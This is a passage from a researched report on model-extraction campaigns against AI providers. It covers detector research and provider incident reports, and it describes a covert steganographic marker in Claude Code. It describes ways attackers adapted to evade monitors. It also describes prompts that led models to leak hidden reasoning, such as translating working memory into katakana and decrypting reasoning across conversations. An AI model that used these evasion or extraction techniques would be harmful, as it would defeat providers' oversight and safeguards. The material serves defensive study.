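With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the linking monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the linking monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard monitor 55%, and each refused about 1.5% of benign conversations. At that rate, a monitor would refuse about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations that accompany 272 harmful ones. To catch 85% of attacks, the linking monitor had to refuse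 4.3% of benign conversations and the standard monitor 9%.

About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the language model rarely had to read across accounts. But the advantage shrank as benign traffic grew, and a real provider may have far more than a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one. The monitor also has to store suspicious requests from many customers, which a zero data retention contract would prohibit.

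### Finding extraction in query patterns

PRADA, an early extraction detector, also followed single accounts. It measures the distances between an account's queries and checks whether they follow a bell curve, as those of legitimate users tend to. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) reported that the detector caught every extraction attack known at the time, with no false positives. But the detector assumes that malicious queries come from clearly different sources, and *D-ADD* (2025) shows that this assumption makes it insensitive to later kinds of model copying.

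PRADA also came from research on image classifiers, and it works badly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original method to text queries, where it flagged 49% of attackers and 52% of legitimate users.

Their own detector ignores individual queries and asks whether a whole batch differs from past legitimate traffic. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If k(x, y) measures how similar two queries are, then

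MMD² = (average k within past traffic) + (average k within the new batch) − 2 × (average k between the two).

If queries are as similar between the two sets as within them, the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set but 0.3 between them, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The provider sets the threshold by comparing legitimate batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

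Liu and colleagues tested this on fourteen pairings of extraction queries with legitimate ones, in batches of 1,500. The detector flagged 0.3% of legitimate batches. It flagged every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, 94% of batches when the attacker's share was a tenth, and 59% when it was a twentieth. A rival method caught 70.5% of batches with a twentieth, but it also flagged 14% of legitimate batches. In a smaller comparison, increasing the batch size from 100 queries to 1,500 raised detection at a twentieth from 1% to 74%. The computation needs only a compact embedding model, but a flag on a batch from many users does not identify the attacker.

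Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, set a harder test using real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Khilar inserted 50 accounts that jointly ran an extraction campaign, and assumed that the provider could not link them by payment or network data. The most robust detector looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. On 17 weeks of data not used in its design, this detector caught a campaign of mathematics questions every time, with false alarms in 1.9% of tests. Analysing a week's traffic took about 0.2 seconds on one modest graphics processor. In earlier weeks, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught at most 1% of such campaigns.

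Khilar also ran the MMD test on the earlier weeks. It caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns and raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, although Khilar had set the threshold to give a rate of 1%. Khilar's set-up differed from Liu and colleagues', but the result suggests that a detector can perform much better on tidy datasets than on traffic that changes from week to week.

Even Khilar's better result depends on the inserted accounts being a large share of the total. They made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each test, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

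Legitimate users can also look like a campaign. When ten accounts ran a standard mathematics test to evaluate the model, Khilar's best detector flagged them every time, because it detects a coordinated change of topic and not the reason for it. Khilar proved that if a legitimate group behaving exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then no test based on queries can catch the campaign more than α/π of the time. If such groups appear in half of all weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the limit is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. The limit applies whether or not the provider keeps its detection rule secret.

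Providers usually have other evidence, such as the times at which each request arrives and each answer ends. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses the patterns left in these times by the software that divides a campaign's work among accounts. The method starts from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, already identified by another alarm, and ranks all other accounts by how well their timing fits the pattern. For several common types of software, it reached AUCs of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, though it did worse on others.

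Khilar inserted 11 campaigns into records from a real AI service. The detectors recognised 10 of them and flagged at most 4% of random groups of accounts. They also flagged a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, because timing shows only that accounts share software, and a person has to find out why.

These experiments do not predict how well a provider will do against real campaigns. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data harvested by those campaigns.

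### When offenders learn the rule

An example with invented numbers shows what a provider could lose if its detection rule leaked. Suppose that 1% of sessions involve extraction, and that a secret rule flags 60% of them and 2% of all other sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, the rule flags 60 of the 100 extraction sessions and 198 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so about 23% of its 258 flags are correct.

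If offenders learn the rule and only 5% of their sessions still trigger it, it flags 5 extraction sessions and still flags the same 198 legitimate ones, so only about 2.5% of flags are right. At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer needs nearly seven hours to find one extraction session, up from 43 minutes.

The provider could also announce that it monitors for extraction but keep the rule secret. If a quarter of the offenders then left, the rule would catch 45 of the remaining 75 sessions.

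| Situation | Extraction sessions | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are right | Extraction missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and rule both secret | 100 | 60 | 198 | 23% | 40 |
| Offenders know the rule | 100 | 5 | 198 | 2.5% | 95 |
| Monitoring announced, rule secret, a quarter of offenders leave | 75 | 45 | 198 | 19% | 30 |

The announcement makes the flags slightly less accurate, but less extraction gets through. Publishing the rule could also deter some offenders. About 58% of offenders would have to leave for the published rule to let through no more extraction than the secret rule. Of every 100 extraction sessions, 42 would then remain, and 95% of those, about 40, would get through, which matches the number under the secret rule.

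A lower false-positive rate can protect innocent users better than secrecy does. If the rule flagged only 0.1% of legitimate sessions, about 86% of its flags would be correct while it stayed secret, and about a third would be correct after offenders had learned it. Even that third would be a larger share than the original rule achieved in secret, though the rule would then miss most extraction. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier it uses to block extraction of Claude's reasoning.

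Detectors usually do worse against people who adapt to them, but the loss can be much smaller than in the example. In one pairing that Liu and colleagues tested, attackers who adapted to the detector reduced its detection rate from 84% to 70% when their queries made up a twentieth of the traffic. When their queries made up a tenth or more, the detector still caught every batch. In Khilar's study of query monitoring, where the attackers adapted in a different way, one detector's rate fell from 86% to zero, while another still caught the campaign at least half the time. A provider that depends on the first of Khilar's detectors has far more reason to keep it secret than one that depends on the second.

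Adapting to avoid detection can also make the stolen data less useful. In Liu and colleagues' test, the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Khilar trained a small model on each campaign's data and measured how much its mathematics improved. Data from campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an easily detected campaign. That result comes from one small model and one mathematics test. Khilar also found that a model that already has a skill may need only a little data to bring it out, in which case the attacker loses nothing by avoiding detection.

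The most direct evidence on openness comes from a test in which Brown and colleagues gave six people full access to their account-linking monitor for two months. The testers could see how it scored and grouped their requests. They made more than 100,000 attempts and found two weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve the design. The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead it directly. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they divided a task within one conversation, a problem that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had studied in 2025.

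The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that the researchers had not designed it for, because testers reused similar attempts across accounts. So a monitor can remain useful when its opponents know how it works. But every group of testers had this access, so the exercise cannot show how much the knowledge helped them. The detector also changed during the two months, so the results do not describe a single version.

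Khilar's timing study includes a method for detecting when the same software controls two accounts. The provider flips a random coin for each request from one account and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If requests from another account tend to start later after heads than after tails, the same software probably controls both. The provider can reshuffle the coin results many times to calculate how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. It can publish the method, as Khilar did, because only the coin flips need to stay secret. This is similar to Kerckhoffs's principle that only a cipher's key should need secrecy.

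In one version of the test, users' software could recognise every delay, while in another it did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. Delaying answers for everyone added 76 milliseconds on average, about 1% of the time a typical answer takes. Khilar recommends delaying answers only for accounts that are already under suspicion. If the provider did not tell the account owners, the delay would be a hidden intervention, though a much milder one than giving them weaker answers.

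### Looking for copying in the finished model

A provider can also look for extraction without monitoring users, by examining a rival model it suspects of being a copy. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) does this with mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. The investigators train one such model on the original model's text and another on the suspect's, then compare how the two divide up the work. In a small test with DeepSeek-R1 as the original, the method distinguished copies from other models with 100% accuracy. It requires considerable computation because each of the two trained models has 16 billion parameters. Because the test was small, the false-positive rate among the many models on the market remains uncertain.

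Another approach is to watermark the original model's answers by giving their word choices a slight statistical pattern set by a secret key. A model trained on the answers may pick up the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) compares the suspect model's text with the watermarked text by calculating how training on each would change a fixed reference model. It removes the similarity that comes from doing the same task, then checks whether what remains matches the real key better than decoy keys. For an unrelated model, the real key has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first against 99 decoys. A company that tested 70 unrelated models by this standard would have about a 50% chance of falsely accusing at least one, since 1 − 0.99<sup>70</sup> is about 0.5.

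Similarity alone is weaker evidence that one model was trained on another's answers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models before and after such training. The training made it harder for classifiers to distinguish these models from the one whose answers they learned from, although some differences remained. An investigator usually sees only the finished rival model and cannot make this comparison. Two models may also resemble each other because they learned from similar public text.

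These tests also detect copying too late to stop it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that a watermark can support a legal claim but does not prevent extraction, and that most watermarks alter the model's output. Innocent customers would therefore also receive slightly altered text. A provider could tell them about the watermark and keep only the key secret. The test does not require the provider to store anyone's prompts, and a false positive would implicate a rival company instead of an ordinary user. But the test cannot identify the accounts that collected the data.

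### The missing comparison

None of these studies discloses a detector to some users and hides it from others. Most use recorded or simulated requests, which cannot change in response to a notice, so these studies can measure detection but not deterrence. Human testers can adapt, but their job is to attack the system, so a warning would not make them stop.

A laboratory could answer part of the question by randomly assigning testers to three groups. The first would know nothing about the monitor, the second would know only that it exists, and the third would also know its rule. If the second group did as badly as the first at evading the monitor and the third did much better, the result would support disclosing the monitoring while keeping the rule secret.

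Measuring deterrence would require a field trial. A provider introducing a new detector could announce it to a random half of its customers and compare attempted misuse, false positives and cancellations between the two halves. Customers might tell each other about the announcement, and one offender might have accounts in both halves, so the comparison would be imperfect. The customers who weren't told would be under covert monitoring throughout the trial.

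## What providers' own reports show about detection

Instead of such trials, AI companies publish reports on the campaigns they have caught. Unlike laboratory testers, the people in these cases chose their own methods and had money at stake. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many campaigns it missed.

### Three campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges.

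| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial versions of political questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata leading to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools, computer vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
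| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents | Metadata, shared infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

Some of these signals link accounts to each other. If fifty supposedly unrelated customers pay with the same card, one person or firm probably controls all the accounts. Timing can also link accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, and Anthropic inferred that software was dividing the work among them to get more done and avoid detection.

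An honest company that spreads its work over ten accounts can produce the same pattern, as Khilar's tests showed, so Anthropic also needed evidence of who was behind the accounts and what they wanted. It identified people by matching account metadata to staff profiles. Anthropic has not revealed which details matched, but a username also used on a public website could be enough. It inferred the accounts' purpose from their prompts. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which few ordinary customers need but which makes good training data.

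In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is useful support for Anthropic's conclusion if the other company reached its own conclusion before hearing Anthropic's, because a coincidence in one company's records is unlikely to recur in another's.

DeepSeek's campaign was less than 1% of the total, and must have been a tiny share of Claude's traffic. Khilar found no reliable way to detect such small campaigns from queries alone. Anthropic's success suggests that detection works much better when providers use payment, timing and account data as well as the text of the prompts.

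### The value of watching MiniMax

The MiniMax case is the best evidence for observing a campaign quietly. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic wrote that early detection gave it "unprecedented visibility" into every stage of a campaign, from collecting data to launching the product.

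Anthropic has not said when it first noticed the campaign, when it closed the accounts or whether it delayed on purpose. It may have left the accounts open to watch the campaign, or its investigation may have taken that long.

If Anthropic had emailed the account holders as soon as it became suspicious, it would still have had most of its evidence about who they were, because the metadata was already in its records. It could also still have compared the campaign's dates with MiniMax's product plans. But it would probably have missed the 24-hour switch. The email would have given the operators a reason to change their prompts and move to new accounts, and Anthropic might then have seen the new traffic without recognising whose it was. This is not certain, because resellers lose accounts all the time and might have treated a warning as routine.

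While Anthropic watched, MiniMax kept collecting data, and soon from Anthropic's newest model. If MiniMax had spread its 13 million exchanges evenly over a hypothetical 100 days, each extra week of watching would have given it about 900,000 more. Anthropic now knows that an extractor may switch to a new model within a day, so it can tighten its checks before each launch. It would learn much less from watching a second company do the same.

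Google's experience suggests that a provider can learn much about an attack without delaying its response. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make the Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. In one prompt, the attackers told Gemini to keep the language of its thinking "strictly consistent" with the user's. Google recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but still learned the campaign's size. The range of questions also suggested that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name the attackers, however, and it may have had less evidence about them than Anthropic had about MiniMax.

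Users also sometimes stay after a model refuses a request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user still had ChatGPT edit status reports on similar work, and from these OpenAI learned of an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The reports also suggested that the operation against the prime minister had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. A notice that investigators are reading the account would be more alarming than a refusal, so it might have made this user leave.

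Waiting is much harder to justify when the misuse has victims. OpenAI also banned a network, probably based in Cambodia, that ran a romance scam and was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. If it defrauded 300 a month, two more weeks of observation could have meant 140 more victims. Extraction mainly harms the company that owns the model. Anthropic argues that it also endangers the public, because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

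The MiniMax case therefore supports delaying individual notice for a limited time during an investigation. It does not support hiding the existence of monitoring, because MiniMax used Claude despite it.

### Alibaba and the growing counts

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a larger accusation, which Anthropic made in a June letter to two US senators. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, so a single account would again have looked like a busy programmer's.

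By September the figures were far higher. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new threat report described nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic linked 151 million of these, from May to July, to Alibaba.

Even if that figure includes everything in the June letter, about 122 million exchanges are missing from the letter's count. Some may have taken place after 5 June, in which case the campaign continued on a large scale after Anthropic had found it. Anthropic must have missed the rest in its first count. Its published totals are therefore best read as what it had found by a certain date.

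### Four prompts per user

OpenAI's largest published extraction case shows that a campaign can spread its prompts thinly across thousands of users. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that low-level activity began on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the operation on 28 July.

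The attackers exploited a flaw in how OpenAI protected its models' reasoning. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out in plain text, so they didn't have to break the encryption themselves. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

It is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately watched this campaign for four weeks. Johnson wrote that the company first spotted the activity on 1 July. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July, and investigators could have found that activity later by searching old records.

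OpenAI banned the accounts, strengthened its sign-up checks and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the flaw that had let users decrypt one conversation's reasoning in another. Attackers can get around a ban by opening a new account, but the fix still works when they know about it. OpenAI could therefore describe the method publicly in September without helping anyone repeat it on its own service, although it said other companies' models had the same weakness.

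### Whether publication changed the attackers' methods

Extraction continued after Anthropic's February report. The Alibaba campaign began 58 days later. Moonshot also seems to have continued after Anthropic named it. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, also accuses Moonshot of extracting data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released only in June. Nobody knows how much extraction there would have been without the publicity.

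Anthropic reported in September that the companies had developed increasingly complex ways around its defences. In one example that Сизов quotes, the attacker told Claude to act as a translator and turn its previous working memory into Japanese, using only the katakana script. A filter looking for leaked reasoning in English might well miss the result. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some companies silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and some bought records of other people's conversations from resellers.

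The last of these methods is especially hard to detect. When a reseller sells old conversations, real customers wrote the prompts for their own purposes and the buyer never contacts the provider, so a monitor has no unusual queries to find.

But the attackers may not have learned any of this from the published reports. Moonshot had already turned to extracting Claude's reasoning late in the campaign that Anthropic described in February. Attackers also learn from being blocked. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and tests for whether a provider has tampered with its answers. Just Security notes that, within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic had banned.

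To show that attackers learned from a published report, a provider would need to find that the specific behaviour described in the report changed soon after publication. For example, accounts might stop sharing payment methods in the week after Anthropic mentioned them. None of the companies has published such a comparison, although they have the records to make one.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after a ban. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models, so OpenAI could see only part of the work.

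### What was public and what stayed secret

Customers could have known that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google monitor their services and ban people who break the rules, but not which combination of signals would expose them or that investigators had already linked their accounts. Most of these cases therefore seem to have come from disclosed monitoring with secret detection rules.

Some misusers took no precautions. People in the Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". They either didn't know about the monitoring or didn't think it would matter, so disclosing it neither deterred them nor helped them hide.

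None of the companies reports catching misuse through a kind of data it had concealed from users. This is only weak evidence that covert monitoring is unnecessary, because a company that relied on a concealed signal, such as the hidden marker in Claude Code aimed at resellers, would have good reason not to report it.

The companies have also published some of the signals they use for detection. In February, Anthropic listed the hallmarks of extraction as huge volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI publicly advise AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest.

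A reseller who reads this advice can avoid the signal by using each subscription less, but will then need more subscriptions to run the same campaign, four times as many if each has to stay at a quarter of its limit. The signal therefore raises costs even for resellers who know about it, so a provider loses little by disclosing that it uses the signal, as long as it keeps the exact threshold secret.

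Automation makes banned accounts easier to replace. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a freely available program designed to open premium accounts, get past human-verification and phone-number checks, and cancel the subscription immediately. One group that Google links to China tried to use it. Another group used relay software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so banning one account barely interrupts the work. Google recommends looking for the network infrastructure behind such relays, which is harder for operators to replace than an account.

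### Sharing what each company sees

When a campaign uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators, such as suspicious network addresses, with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body.

Leads can also come from outside the AI industry. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from the messaging service WhatsApp led to an investigation of another Cambodian scam network. Scammers may use ChatGPT only to translate and draft messages, which looks harmless, while the messaging service can see them contacting strangers in bulk.

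The US government wants more of this information sharing. In April, the White House published a memo on extraction by Chinese companies, and ASIS International reported that the administration planned to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them coordinate. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that bundle access to several models.

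Sharing makes a company's detection rules more useful without requiring it to publish them, but it also makes false positives more harmful. If one company wrongly lists a small firm's network address as suspicious, several others may restrict the firm at once, and the firm would struggle to find out which company made the mistake.

### What outsiders cannot check

These reports count only the campaigns a provider caught, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. A provider could estimate the rate by comparing two independent sources. Suppose its own monitoring finds 60 campaigns, outside tips reveal 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitoring caught 12 of the 20 campaigns in the tips, or 60%. If it catches the same share of all campaigns, there were about 100, and both methods missed about 32.

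Biologists use this technique to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate would be too low if conspicuous campaigns tend to appear on both lists. Companies that share indicators would also have to exclude any tips that their own data had prompted. A provider could still publish the result without revealing any detection rule.

The reports also lack a comparison group. Anthropic did not test a warning on some of MiniMax's accounts and compare them with the rest, so any claim about the effect a warning would have had is a guess.

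Attribution is even harder to check. Anthropic wrote that it published its February findings to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake, but it released a summary of its conclusions and not the metadata behind them. Johnson pointed out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told him that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". This is plausible, since the evidence might reveal the detection rule, but withholding it leaves the accused company with nothing specific to answer.

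Other accusers offer some support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to gain access to American models. The three government agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. But OpenAI competes with these companies, and the agencies may have relied partly on what American AI companies told them.

The agencies' advisory also wrongly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek extracted between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. The error gives outsiders a reason to want to see the underlying records, though it does not disprove the accusation.

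The companies also benefit from these findings. In the February report, Anthropic used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. It sent the Alibaba letter to the senators before a hearing on AI. Osmonbekov (2026) described the accusation as part of an appeal for government help, when investors were asking whether Anthropic could defend its technical lead. Anthropic also had a reason for caution with those investors, because reporting 151 million stolen exchanges meant admitting that its lead was easy to copy.

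OpenAI had a similar interest in one of its reports on propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably Chinese, that spread claims that data centres raise families' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres. It called the debate over them legitimate, but its report could lead readers to dismiss genuine local opponents as foreign agents.

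The accused companies have said very little. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not yet publicly answered the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Freifeld's questions in June. According to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment. A detailed denial might require the companies to reveal how they train their models, so their silence is not an admission.

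Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Fortune (2026) asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using false identities and stolen payment cards is fraud whatever the purpose, but a customer who pays honestly and then trains a model on the answers may only be breaking a contract. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that enforcement can stop distillation, and the figures since February give that view some support.

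## The hidden marker in Claude Code

Between April and June 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, hid a marker in some of the requests it sent. The marker showed whether a request passed through a server linked to a reseller or a Chinese company, and whether the user's computer used a Chinese time zone. Anthropic had not told users that the program collected this information, so the monitoring was covert. Outside developers found the marker by examining the program, and an Anthropic engineer then confirmed it. This case is therefore much easier to check than the extraction campaigns AI companies describe in their own reports.

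### How one sentence carried three answers

Claude Code sends the model the date and other background information along with the user's request. On 30 June 2026, the sentence giving the date normally read `Today's date is 2026-06-30.` In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, the independent developer Thereallo (2026) described a function that could replace the apostrophe with a character that looks almost the same, and could also replace the hyphens in the date with slashes. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

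The changes encoded the answers to three yes-or-no questions.

1. Did the server that received the requests have an address on a listed domain? The list included Chinese companies, AI companies and many resellers. One entry was simply "cn", so every address ending in .cn matched.
2. Did the address contain one of eleven keywords, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot", that point to Chinese AI companies?
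3. Was the computer's time zone Shanghai or Urumqi?

The apostrophe gave the first two answers.

| What the server's address matched | Character used | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary apostrophe | `Today's` |
| A listed domain | Right single quotation mark | `Today’s` |
| A laboratory keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe | `Todayʼs` |
| Both | Modifier letter prime | `Todayʹs` |

The date format encoded the third answer, with slashes for a Chinese time zone and hyphens for any other. Four possible apostrophe characters and two date formats allowed eight versions of the sentence, enough to encode three bits of information.

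Suppose Wei, a programmer in Chengdu, buys access to Claude from a reseller. The reseller's address is on the list but contains no laboratory keyword, and Wei's computer uses the Shanghai time zone. On 30 June, Claude Code writes `Today’s date is 2026/06/30.` The reseller forwards the request through an account registered to a supposed customer in Ohio. Anthropic can tell from the curly apostrophe and the slashes that someone is using this American account through a listed server, on a computer set to Chinese time.

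Thereallo also found that the program stored both lists in scrambled form. The scrambling was weak, since a single number could reverse it, but it kept the names from showing up in a plain text search of the program.

The evidence that the code was Anthropic's is strong. Thereallo's copy of the program carried Anthropic's digital signature. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, a study of the program by the Chinese security company Antiy, confirms that it collected and uploaded information such as the computer's time zone.

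### Who the marker could identify

Some descriptions made the marker sound broader than it was. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes code that fingerprints "users in China or those using Chinese proxies". Stan (2026) wrote in *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* that the markers flagged users in Chinese time zones.

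The function first checked where the program was sending its requests. If the user had kept Anthropic's official address, the function stopped before it looked at the time zone. A programmer in Shanghai who used a VPN (a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country) to reach the official address therefore sent an unmarked sentence. The function missed some users in China, and it could also mark people elsewhere.

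Many legitimate customers change the address. For example, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tells its customers how to send Claude Code's requests through its AI Gateway. Thereallo lists companies with internal gateways and researchers with unusual set-ups among those who might change the address.

Most of these customers would have matched nothing, but the keyword check was crude because it looked for each keyword anywhere in the address. "Minimax" is a Chinese AI company but also a rule in game theory, and "moonshot" is an English word for an ambitious project. A university group that named its gateway "minimax" would have looked like a Chinese AI laboratory. Similarly, a developer in Toronto who used an employer's gateway with a laptop still on Shanghai time after a family visit would have sent a date with slashes.

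Nobody outside Anthropic knows what happened to accounts that sent marked requests. If a match only led an investigator to look more closely, a false positive may have done little harm. If a match counted towards a ban, the user could not have known that a server's name or a laptop's clock had contributed to it.

### Why the marker was in the prompt

Anthropic could have sent the same three answers in a separate data field, as programs usually do with usage statistics. It probably chose the prompt because a reseller's server sits between the user and Anthropic. The reseller can delete a separate field without making Claude's answers worse. But the reseller has to pass on the prompt, because Claude needs it to answer, and has no obvious reason to suspect a sentence about the date.

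This also helps explain the laboratory keywords. If a user connects Claude Code to a server that runs DeepSeek's own model, the request never reaches Anthropic. Anthropic can see the keyword marker only if the laboratory's server forwards the request to Claude. Anthropic later accused some Chinese companies of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, and a marked prompt would be useful evidence of this.

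The marker could also help against resellers who sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies, because it depended only on the customer's computer and the route the request took, not on what the customer asked.

Because the marker was in the prompt, Claude received it too. In principle, Anthropic could have trained or instructed the model to give weaker answers to marked requests, which would have been a hidden intervention. Antiy connects the incident with "Sleeper Agents", an earlier Anthropic paper in which researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave another. But Antiy draws a firm conclusion only about data collection. Thereallo examined the program on the user's computer and not the model, so that work cannot show whether marked requests received different answers.

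### From the source leak to the Chinese warning

On 31 March 2026, shortly before the release of the first version known to contain the marker, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. According to *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, version 2.1.88 included a file that pointed to about 1,900 source files. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes the leak to a packaging error.

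Developers began reading the roughly 512,000 lines within hours. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that they found code that appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration. After that, Anthropic had good reason to expect that outsiders would study later versions closely and eventually find any hidden feature.

The marker's exact start date is uncertain. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called it "an experiment we launched in March". The Reddit user LegitMichel777, who first exposed the marker, traced it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. The team may have started work in March and released the result a few days later. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check.

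Whichever date is right, the marker had been in the program for at least ten weeks when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models on 12 June. This rules out the suggestion in Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) that the suspension may have prompted the experiment.

Thereallo published the analysis on 30 June, after the marker had been secret for about three months. Shihipar confirmed the feature on X the same day and wrote that the next day's release should remove it completely. The date of the X post comes from AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026).

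On 2 July, Alibaba told its employees that it had added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software and would ban it at work from 10 July. Shen (2026) quoted the internal notice in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba told staff to use its own coding tool, Qoder, instead. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* that staff also had to remove Claude models from work computers.

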